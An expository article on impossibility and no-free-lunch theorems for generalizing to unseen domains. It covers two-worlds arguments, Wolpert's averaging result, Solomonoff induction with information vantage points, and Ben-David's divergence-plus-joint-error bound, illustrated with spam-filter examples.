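# Impossibility and no-free-lunch results for generalizing to unseen domains

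## What a guarantee on unseen domains would have to say

Generalization to unseen domains is the problem of learning a prediction rule from data gathered in one setting and using it in another, for which the learner has no labeled data and sometimes no data at all. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, has had general guarantees since the 1970s for training and test data from the same setting. Those guarantees don't hold when the settings differ, but two kinds of theorem cover that case. Bounds limit how badly a learner can do if the settings resemble each other in some stated respect. Impossibility results prove that when the resemblance is missing or too weak, no learning method can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

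Spam filtering is the usual example. A mail provider trains a filter on messages that a group of users have marked as spam or legitimate, then installs it for a new user. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) introduces the problem with this case, in which users mostly agree on what counts as spam but the new user receives a different mix of mail. In *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples* (Bickel and Scheffer, 2006), every user has a different mix, which can be seen only in that user's unlabeled inbox. The labeled messages come from public collections that represent most inboxes poorly.

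Real filters lose accuracy when the mail changes, but by very different amounts. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting email threats, includes a table of such losses from other studies. Gmail's spam filter fell from 0.968 to 0.888 in F1 after a language model rephrased the messages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much spam a filter catches with how often its alarms are right. A classifier built on the language model BERT fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a different score, when its test mail and training mail came from different collections, which is closer to a change of mailbox than rephrasing is. The paper's own system lost about 0.04 in F1. Anyone installing a filter would want to know beforehand how large a loss to expect.

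### Domains, errors and classes of rules

Let each input be a message and each label be 1 (spam) or 0 (legitimate). A *domain* is a probability distribution over input-label pairs. It determines how often each input occurs and how probable the label 1 is for that input. The *source*, S, is the domain that supplies the labeled training data, and the *target*, T, is the domain on which the learner has to perform. Domains can differ by problem length as well as by place or person. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fits its training data on five-digit addition perfectly and fails on six-digit numbers.

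A prediction rule h assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Its *error* on T, written err_T(h), is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a random pair (x, y) from T, and err_S(h) is the same probability for S. A *hypothesis class* H is a set of rules, and theorists ask how close a learner comes to the best rule in H. The simplest learner is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), also called standard training, which picks a rule from H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

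We will often use one small class, the *threshold rules*. Suppose a spam filter uses only the sender's familiarity, a number x between 0 and 1, with 0 for a complete stranger and 1 for a daily correspondent. The threshold rule h_t labels a message as spam if x is less than t and as legitimate otherwise. The class contains one rule for every t in the unit interval. If s < t, the rules h_s and h_t disagree exactly when s ≤ x < t.

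The class is infinite but weak, and its *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how weak. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single input either label, but no threshold can label the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1, so their VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 2 for rules that label an interval 1 and everything else 0, since no interval can label three points in a row 1, 0, 1.

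### The ordinary guarantee, and where it uses one distribution

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a guarantee for a finite class H of rules, at least one of which makes no errors, when the m training examples are drawn independently from the domain where the learner will be tested. If m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε, where |H| is the number of rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM returns a rule with error at most ε. With 1,000 rules, 231 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

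To prove this, call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets one random training example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). The stated m makes this at most δ. ERM returns a rule with no training mistakes, so with probability at least 1 − δ that rule has error at most ε.

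The argument uses the same-distribution assumption to get from a bad rule's error to its chance of getting a training example right. That chance is one minus the error only because the training example comes from the distribution that defines the error. When the training domain S differs from the test domain T, the chance is 1 − err_S(h), but a bad rule is now one with err_T(h) > ε, and nothing in probability theory connects the two errors. A rule can have an error of 0 on S and 1 on T, in which case it gets every training example right with probability 1, however many there are.

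For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln(|H|). A class is learnable in this same-distribution setting exactly when d is finite, and ERM then needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the best rule in H, whether or not that rule is perfect. For thresholds, if one of them is perfect, ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice, or 106 at the accuracy and confidence used above. These numbers hold for every distribution, which makes it easy to overlook the remaining condition that training and test examples come from the same one.

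Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues pointed out that training data can fail to reveal an unsuitable class when the domain changes. When training and test data come from the same domain, every rule in an unsuitable class makes many training mistakes, given enough data. Across domains, the true labels can agree with some rule in H on the source but be far from every rule in H on the target. Testing the filter on fresh messages from the old mailboxes doesn't reveal this either, because those messages also come from S. In their 2006 paper, they argued that such cases do not occur in realistic problems when the class is rich enough, because the labeling is usually about as simple in one domain as in the other. Their proof does not establish this claim.

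A guarantee for a new domain therefore has to state a condition on S, T and H together under which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error on T exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most ε. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked that such a condition be mathematically precise, that it be strong enough to yield a guarantee, and that an expert in the application be able to judge whether it holds. Their impression at the time was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements.

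### What the learner has to go on

How much a condition must supply depends on the data the learner has. The learner has the least when it gets only a labeled sample from S, as when the provider has the old users' marked mail and the new user has not received anything yet. It must then choose a rule without knowing what sort of messages will arrive.

More often, the new inbox already holds unlabeled messages, and the learner can use them together with the labeled source data. This setting is called *domain adaptation*. Pfahringer, in *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, describes a 2006 spam classification challenge whose organizers chose a setup that favored methods able to learn from both labeled and unlabeled messages. The unlabeled messages show which inputs T produces, and so whether the training mail included anything like them, but not which of them are spam. A learner may also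 ignore them. Ben-David (2012), in the talk *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, calls a method conservative if it learns the source task and applies the resulting rule unchanged to the target, and adaptive if it adjusts the rule to what is known about the target.

The learner may instead have labeled mail from several mailboxes, kept apart as separate domains, and have to classify mail from a mailbox it has no data from. *Domain generalization* covers both this case and the single-source case. Having several sources lets the learner compare them, which a single source does not allow. If a word is associated with spam in one mailbox and with legitimate mail in another, the learner has reason not to rely on it in a new one.

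A proof that no method succeeds with a labeled source sample and unlabeled target inputs also covers methods that have only the same source sample, because a method may ignore the target inputs. The argument does not extend to learners that also have target labels, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restrict their theorems to learners without them.

### For every learner, some world

A *world* is a source and a target, including their labels. A condition suffices for learning if a single learner, with fixed sample sizes for each ε and δ, succeeds in every world that satisfies the condition. An impossibility theorem shows that every learner fails in some world that satisfies the condition, though that world may be different for each learner.

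The reverse order would make a much stronger and false claim, that there is a world in which every learner fails. In any world where some rule labels the target correctly, a method that ignores its data and always outputs that rule makes no errors. That method is useless elsewhere, but it still counts as a learner. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build this into their no-free-lunch theorem for a single domain, in which every learner fails on some task that another learner would master.

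An impossibility theorem also does not establish how often bad worlds occur. Its conclusion typically has the form "with probability at least 1/2, the error is at least 1/2", where the probability is over the random draw of the training sample within the bad world, not the chance of failure in practice. The theorem assigns no probability to the worlds themselves, so a filter could work well for thousands of new users without contradicting any theorem of this kind.

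A small change in the order of these choices can matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues define four goals for extrapolation that differ only in what the amount of training may depend on. If it may depend on both the true rule and the sequence in which inputs reach the learner, the goal can be met for any class whose rules can be numbered one after another. If the same amount must work for every sequence, the goal cannot be met for any class of more than two rules unless the set of possible inputs is finite, even if the amount may vary with the true rule. In the 2010 theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the source and the target's inputs are fixed before the learner is chosen, and only the target's labels are chosen afterwards. The learner's designer may therefore know both input distributions exactly and still have no guarantee.

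### Two worlds with the same data

An impossibility proof has to construct a world in which the learner fails, and the most common way to do this is a *two-worlds argument*. Consider spam rules that set a threshold on sender familiarity, x. Suppose that in the old users' mail every sender is either fairly unfamiliar (x below 0.4) or well known (x of 0.6 or more), with x spread evenly over those two ranges. The new user hears only from half-known senders, perhaps shops and newsletters, with x spread evenly from 0.4 up to 0.6. In one world the correct threshold is 0.4, so all of the new user's mail is legitimate, and in the other it is 0.6, so all of it is spam.

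The two rules give the same label to every message that the source can produce and opposite labels to every message that the target can produce. A learner therefore receives the same labeled messages, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. The unlabeled target messages are the same too.

Any rule h that the learner might output, from the class or outside it, labels each target message 0 or 1. That label is correct in one of the two worlds and wrong in the other. Summed over all target messages, the probabilities that h errs in the first world and in the second therefore add up to exactly 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The threshold 0.5 has an error of 1/2 in each world, and the threshold 0.6 is always right in one and always wrong in the other.

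The argument so far covers a single rule, but a learner can output different rules for different samples. For every possible sample, the rule it outputs has an error of at least 1/2 in at least one of the two worlds. We can group the samples by the world in which this happens. Every sample belongs to at least one group and is equally probable in both worlds, so at least one group has probability at least 1/2. In that group's world, the learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The same argument covers a randomized learner if we count its coin tosses as part of the sample.

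More training mail does not help here, and neither does a smaller class of rules, since thresholds already have VC dimension 1 and include a perfect rule for each world. A single marked message from the new user would show which world is the true one, because it would be consistent with only one of them. Without such a message, the learner needs an assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

The argument also applies when the two labelings disagree on only a share p of the target's messages. A learner's errors under the two labelings then add up to at least p, so one of them is at least p/2. For example, if the labelings disagree on the fifth of a new user's mail that comes from half-known senders, every learner has an error of at least 10 percent under one of them.

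*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo and yellow in every test photo. The rule "cat or dog" and the rule "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if the pixel is yellow" fit the training data equally well and are nearly equally easy for the network to represent, but they give opposite answers on every test photo. No one expects a network to learn the swapped rule, yet the training photos contain no evidence against it. Aaronson, Lee and Li conclude that whether the network does well on the test photos depends on which rules its learning algorithm favors by default.

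## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for an inductive bias

An *inductive bias* is a preference among rules that fit the training data equally well. For example, a network may ignore the color of one corner pixel even though a rule that uses it fits the training photos just as well. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can generalize without an inductive bias. They concern a single domain, where the data distribution stays the same between training and use, so the difficulty comes only from inputs absent from the training data.

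### Why all learners tie on average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings, there are eight possible sequences of outcomes. A person who always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. All 128 possible prediction methods have the same tally, including predicting the opposite of the previous morning's outcome. To see why, fix a method and list, for each sequence, the mornings on which it errs. The method and the list together determine the outcome on every morning, so no two sequences share a list. Since there are eight possible lists, each occurs exactly once.

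*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the general no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labeled examples. The theorem concerns a learner's error on inputs outside the training sample, averaged with equal weight over all possible labelings of the inputs. With two labels, this average is 1/2 for every learner, every distribution of the inputs, and every training sample that leaves some input unseen.

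The proof only requires counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. A labeling that agrees with the data can assign any label to each of the other n − m inputs, so there are k^(n−m) such labelings. For any one unseen input, each label appears in k^(n−m−1) of these labelings, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still take any labels. Any prediction for that input is therefore correct in 1/k of the labelings.

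The same share applies to each unseen input, and so to any weighted average of them, which is why the distribution of the inputs does not matter. It also applies whatever labels the training inputs have. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the theorem in this form, with an average loss of (k − 1)/k, the chance that a random guess is wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald caution that the result need not hold for loss functions that do more than count wrong labels.

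The proof makes no use of how the learner works, so the theorem covers any method that turns training data into a rule, including both cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation holds back part of the training data, trains several methods on the rest and keeps the one that does best on the part held back, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert concluded that each beats the other equally often if we weight the wins by their size. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation, and that labelings on which it wins are hard to produce. He attributes the universal preference for cross-validation to an assumption about the world that no one has yet formalized.

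The theorem is consistent with the ordinary guarantee for training and test data from one domain, which is that a bad rule will rarely do well on the training data. Suppose coin tosses determine all the labels, and someone proposes a rule before seeing any of them. The rule has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of getting 20 different training inputs right. Even when it does, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

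In his 2020 paper, Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind fix the true labeling and average over training samples, whereas a user knows the sample but not the labeling. He argues that applying these guarantees to the user's situation requires an assumption about which labelings are likely. Accordingly, he argues in his 1996 paper that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together make a low error on unseen inputs probable.

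### The textbook version

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a worst-case result rather than an average one. If a learner gets m training examples and there are at least 2m possible inputs, then there is a domain on which its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors there.

The average over labelings is used only in the proof. Suppose 2m inputs are equally likely. A sample of m examples then leaves at least half of them unseen. By the counting argument, the learner's error on the unseen inputs, averaged over all labelings, is 1/2, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The learner's error must therefore be at least 1/4 on at least one labeling, while a learner that always outputs that labeling makes no errors on it.

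Wolpert excludes the training inputs from the error and the textbook includes them, which is why 1/2 becomes 1/4. More importantly, their conclusions differ. Wolpert's theorem implies that all learners are equally good, but only if all labelings deserve equal weight. The textbook theorem needs no weights and concludes only that no single learner does well on every problem where some learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think only this second conclusion, which allows one learner to be better than another, is justified. They cite Belot's results on predicting sequences of binary outcomes, where for every computable method there is another that does well in all the same cases and in others too, so no computable method is the best.

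The textbook theorem also shows why a learnable class must have finite VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, then for every m the class can produce every labeling of some set of 2m inputs, and the proof above applies. A limit on the VC dimension is a form of inductive bias because it excludes most labelings before any data arrive. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that learning theory can justify a method relative to a class of rules, but has no absolute justification for any class.

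### Nineteen inputs and three known labels

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that inputs 4, 8 and 11 have labels 4, 8 and 11 respectively, and has to predict the label of input 0. About 288 quintillion labelings (19^16) agree with the three examples. Of these, about 15 quintillion (19^15) give input 0 the label 0, and the same number give it each of the other 18 labels.

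Most people would guess the rule f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 the label 0. A competing rule is f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19. The product is zero at the three seen inputs, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f₂ gives 0 the label 9.

The size of a class of rules gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. The ordinary guarantee is stronger for smaller classes, so it is stronger for the 361 rules of the form a₁x + a₀, which we can call lines, than for the 130,321 cubic polynomials in this arithmetic. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 rules, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², and for this class the guarantee gives the same protection against rules that fit the training data by accident. If f₁ is the truth, the lines do well, and the small class of cubics cannot fit most samples of three or more examples. If f₂ is the truth, the reverse is true.

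The second class was tailored to the data, and the guarantee requires the user to fix the class in advance. But a user who happened to choose the second class beforehand would have met that requirement. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the two cases are formally symmetric if we set aside our intuitive preference for the lines. A general preference for low-degree polynomials does not help either. It fails badly on f₃, which labels every input below 10 with 0 and every other input with 10, although most people would call that rule simple too.

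Reducing the number of labelings need not bring the learner any closer to an answer, as the full class of cubics shows. Of the 130,321 cubics, 19 fit the three examples. They have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c from 0 to 18, and each gives input 0 a different label. Restricting the learner to cubics therefore cuts 288 quintillion candidates to 19 but leaves the label of 0 exactly as uncertain as before.

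### Learning from past tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the success of simple rules on earlier problems cannot by itself justify preferring the lines. Suppose the learner faces a series of tasks like the one above, and after each task it finds out the whole correct labeling, which is more than real learners get. There are 19^19 possible labelings, so we can number them. The series of tasks is then itself a labeling problem, where the input is a task's position in the series and the label is the number of its correct labeling. The counting argument applies again, with 19^19 in place of k. However many tasks the learner has completed, each of the 19^19 labelings is correct for the next task in equally many of the ways the series could continue.

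Living things learned a great deal through evolution with no earlier tasks to learn from, but selection teaches a population nothing about new inputs if all possible labelings start out equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed labeling of the 19 inputs. Each day the creatures are given one input x, and only those that label it x survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If all labelings are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 is left after three days. On the fourth day, given a new input, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, or about 5 percent, the same rate as on the first day.

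Now suppose that one creature in a thousand starts with the rule f₁, and the rest are split equally among the labelings, as before. After three days, about 87 percent of the survivors have f₁, and about 88 percent of the population survives the fourth day. If the one in a thousand starts with f₂ instead, about 87 percent of the survivors have f₂ after three days, because it agrees with f₁ on 4, 8 and 11. But f₂ is wrong on all the remaining inputs, so fewer than 1 percent survive the fourth day. Selection amplifies the initial bias equally in both populations, and their survival rates are identical on the first three days.

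Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the real starting population would not have been uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so chemistry would have produced rules that small circuits can compute, such as f₁, more often than others. This explains where a first bias could have come from, but the counting argument does not show whether that bias suits later environments.

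### Whether all labelings deserve equal weight

The no-free-lunch theorems weight every labeling equally, and the main reply is that some labelings may be more likely than others in the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this reply to a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which describes a uniform distribution over labelings as a random universe where learning is impossible. In such a universe, even after a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row, the chance that tomorrow's is tasty is still one half. All learners therefore perform equally well there, but we can infer little from this about how they compare in our universe.

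Wolpert agrees that some learners do better than others in the real world. In his 2020 paper he recommends the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing learners, not as a belief about the world. But he also argues that unequal weights alone do not favor any particular learner. A learner's average performance is the sum, over all labelings, of its performance on each labeling times the probability of that labeling, so it depends on how well performance and probability match. A world in which rules like f₂ are common is just as far from uniform as one in which rules like f₁ are common. Wolpert also shows that the learners tie again if we average over all possible probability distributions of problems.

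Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this last step repeats the original assumption one level up, because it gives all the probability distributions equal weight. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform weights before anyone needs to justify departing from them. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to possible learning problems. They propose treating standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and a class of rules, and judging the methods by how well they do relative to that class. ERM comes close to the best rule in any class of finite VC dimension, while maximizing the training error does not. Cross-validation can be justified over anti-cross-validation in the same way, relative to the methods under comparison, which answers Wolpert's puzzle about cross-validation. Both sides agree that the choice of class remains a bias that the user has to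 supply.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence about which labelings occur in the real world. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are few short programs, so at most one string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. If we choose the labels of a large dataset at random, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of labels can output them. Goldblum and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem from this. On random labels, with high probability, every classifier whose description is short compared with the dataset does almost no better than guessing.

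Real labels are compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of datasets and used them to encode the labels, counting the size of the compressed network as part of the code. This code was much shorter than a plain list of the labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of small images. They could therefore reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were uniformly random. Networks designed for images also did well on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays that the researchers had rearranged into pictures, although such tables have no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences more often than complex ones.

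These experiments are good evidence that many real labelings and many networks favor simplicity, and they undermine the idea that every problem needs a specially designed learner. However, they concern new data from the same domain as the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but they object that the result about past tasks applies to any argument from past success. They also ask what low complexity is relative to, and why we should expect it.

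### A prior that favors short programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer in 1964, which Leonid Levin later improved. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that could have produced it. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, is given random bits as its program. Each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program is about a million times as likely as a 30-bit one. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. After seeing x, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is Bayesian reasoning with a prior that favors short programs, a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

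The method has a guarantee that assumes nothing about the world, uniform or otherwise, and holds for every sequence x, even one chosen by an opponent. If a predictor's loss on a bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then M's total loss on x is log₂(1/M(x)). If M is a weighted sum of many predictors, and one of them, ν, has weight w, then M(x) is at least w·ν(x), so M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most log₂(1/w). For a predictor that a 1,000-bit program can specify, w is about 2^(−1000), so the excess is at most about 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

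The guarantee depends on the language the programs are written in. A rule that takes ten bits to write in one language may take a thousand in another. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always design a code that gives short names to whatever the prior favors. For any prior over strings of a given length, some universal computer yields that prior. A preference for short programs is therefore a definite bias only once we fix the language.

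### Simplicity relative to available information

The 2026 paper replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility. Something is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve or produce it with the information already at hand. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with one short command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call all the available information an *information vantage point*. They model it as a data store, q, that every program can read, and write M^q for the Solomonoff predictor with access to q. If a better programming language is already available, q contains it, and a program needs only a short pointer to use it.

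They then bound the *regret* of M^q, which is how much its total loss exceeds that of a rival predictor with program p:

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant.

The term I_q(p : x) is the number of bits that the rival's program p supplies about the data x beyond what q supplies. The constant depends only on the reference computer. The bound holds because a Solomonoff predictor with access to p can run the rival's program, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Giving that predictor access to q as well raises its loss by at most another constant. Up to a constant, the regret is therefore at most the loss of M^q minus the loss of a predictor that can read both p and q, which is I_q(p : x) by definition.

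A predictor can beat M^q by a wide margin if its code contains a copy of the test answers, but not if its code is long because it contains random numbers, which carry no information about x. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program that writes predictors cannot, on average, put more than a few bits of new information about x into them. Engineers who work only from information in q and add little of their own therefore cannot expect to build a predictor much better than M^q.

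The predictions can be inaccurate even when the bound holds. If the true labeling in the 19-input example is a typical one of the 288 quintillion, M^q does about as badly as guessing on the other inputs, and so does everyone else who has only the three examples and the same background information. If the truth is f₂, M^q will probably favor f₁ and be wrong, but no one without inside information would have picked f₂ either. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, and the bound replaces the goal of low error with the goal of not doing much worse than any method one could actually have used.

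How the learner treats its past also matters, particularly when it moves to a new setting. Suppose a new sequence begins after a long run of zeros. If the learner treats the new sequence as a continuation, its probability that the next bit is 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If it starts afresh and keeps the run only as background information in q, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run was. Starting afresh gives a separate regret bound for each new sequence, but these bounds add up, so the total can be much larger when there are many sequences. The mathematics does not determine which treatment is right for a new domain.

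### Limits of the ideal

The regret bound holds for logarithmic loss, under which an uncertain predictor can hedge by giving both bits a probability of one half. This hedging is not possible when errors are counted. An opponent can always choose the bit to which M^q assigns the lower probability, making every prediction wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on the same sequence, so the gap between M^q's errors and those of the better trivial method grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural, because constructing it requires the incomputable predictor itself. They speculate that some weaker bound holds for other losses, but they do not prove one. The impossibility results for unseen domains are mostly based on error counts, so the regret bound does not directly counter them.

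Solomonoff induction also cannot run on any computer, because it would have to know which programs eventually produce more output, and no algorithm can decide this in general. One can approximate it by simulating all programs in parallel, with less time for longer ones. This approximation can compete with any rival predictor whose program is short and fast, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program, so it is only of theoretical interest. The paper presents M^q as an idealization of learning with unlimited computing power.

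The evidence that actual neural networks favor short programs is only partial. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search through the weights is therefore more likely to find such a function. Narrow networks resemble short programs but are not the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends to all short programs and whether practical training methods share it. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction, using data from random programs. By the no-free-lunch argument, the training data alone cannot explain the networks' success on new inputs, so something in the networks or the training method must already have favored suitable rules.

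### Why a small class is not enough when the domain changes

Within one domain, a modest bias is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, if a small class contains a perfect rule, the ordinary guarantee needs few examples. Across domains, some small classes still work, but others fail. In the 19-input example, two labeled examples determine a line, and therefore the labels of all the other inputs, whatever domain they come from. With cubics, if the source produces only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the learner will never learn the label of 0, no matter how many examples it draws. The threshold rules for spam fail in the same way.

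The result in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) needs only two functions, both of which may be smooth. A no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, needs an unrestricted family of functions and no longer applies under assumptions such as smoothness or sparsity. Suppose the two functions differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the range of inputs that the training data cover, and a learner has n measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Any method of deciding which function produced the data is then right with probability at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) for at least one of the two, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

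If ε is a hundredth of σ, the bound is 52 percent for 100 measurements, 69 percent for 10,000, and close to 100 percent for a million. Enough data can therefore separate functions that differ even slightly on the training range. If the two functions agree exactly there, the bound stays at 50 percent however many measurements there are.

Aguilar and colleagues use the example of the sine function and its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.007. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, so a single measurement there would distinguish them unless it were extremely noisy.

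## Bounds on target error from divergence and joint error

When two rules agree on the source but not on the target, the harm that a wrong choice between them can do depends on how much of the target's data falls where they differ. Ben-David and colleagues turned this observation into a bound in 2006, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended it. For every rule h in a class H,

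err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d + λ.

The *divergence* d measures how differently the two domains spread their inputs over the regions where rules in H disagree. The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. From here on, d means the divergence, not the VC dimension.

### The derivation

Let dis_S(g, h) be the probability that the rules g and h give different labels to a random source input, and let dis_T(g, h) be the same probability for the target. The divergence is the largest gap between the two, over all pairs of rules in H:

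d = max |dis_S(g, h) − dis_T(g, h)|.

The divergence d lies between 0 and 1. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, so for threshold rules, d is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any one interval.

Let h* be the rule in H with the smallest joint error, λ = err_S(h*) + err_T(h*). The bound follows in three steps.

1. If h mislabels a target input, then either h* mislabels it too or the two rules disagree on it. So err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).
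2. By the definition of d, dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + d.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So dis_S(h, h*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality, with the probability that two rules disagree as the distance between them. Combining the three steps bounds the target error of h by err_S(h) + d + λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

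The proof does not depend on how the learner found h, so the bound holds for every rule in H at once, including one that the learner chose using unlabeled target inputs. The bound also does not require the two domains to share a labeling rule.

The bound's derivation goes through h*, which makes the bound loose even when S and T are identical. In that case, if the best rule in H has error e, then d is 0 and λ is 2e, so a learner that finds the best rule gets a bound of 3e. The ordinary guarantee gives e, up to sampling error. Feng and Tian (2024) note this factor of three in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on transfer learning.

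### Why only disagreements count

The *total variation distance* between two domains is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probabilities the two domains give to the same set. Ben-David and colleagues start their 2010 article from a bound that uses this distance, and they give two reasons for replacing it.

One reason is that total variation distance is too strict. Suppose the old users' mail system records familiarity in even thousandths (0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on), the new user's system records it in odd thousandths, and all values are equally common. The two domains have no inputs in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. But every interval contains almost the same share of each domain, and d for thresholds is only 0.002.

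The other reason is that we cannot estimate it from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. If familiarity is a real number, a source sample and a target sample will almost never share a value. The set of sampled source inputs then contains all of the source sample and none of the target sample, even if the two domains are identical. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so they cannot pick out scattered points in this way, and in large samples the share of inputs in every interval is close to its true probability.

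d can be estimated from unlabeled inputs whenever H has finite VC dimension V. With m′ inputs from each domain, the 2010 theorem adds a correction of 4√((2V ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) to the bound. For thresholds at 99 percent confidence, the correction is 0.20 for 10,000 inputs from each domain and 0.02 for a million.

### Telling the domains apart

Estimating d amounts to training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier assigns inputs inside a disagreement region A to the target and all others to the source, the share of target inputs in A minus the share of source inputs in A equals 1 minus the sum of its error rates on the two samples. A classifier may also do the reverse and assign A to the source. The divergence between the samples is therefore 1 minus the smallest sum of error rates that any classifier of either kind achieves. If the best classifier is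 wrong about 10 percent of the inputs from each domain, d is 0.8. If it does no better than a coin toss, d is 0.

Estimating d requires no spam labels, but it does require finding the classifier that best separates the two domains, which is computationally intractable even for linear rules. A worse classifier underestimates d, and a valid guarantee needs a value at least as high as the true one. Estimates from ordinary linear classifiers can therefore indicate which domains are far apart, but they do not yield a guarantee.

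Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence between *Wall Street Journal* articles and biomedical abstracts for a part-of-speech tagger. A linear classifier with three million features told the two kinds of text apart so well that the estimate was 0.90. The tagger, trained on the newspaper, mislabeled 25 percent of the words in the abstracts. That error is far below what the bound allows at a divergence of 0.90, though the comparison is rough because the bound concerns two labels and the tagger used the full set of parts of speech.

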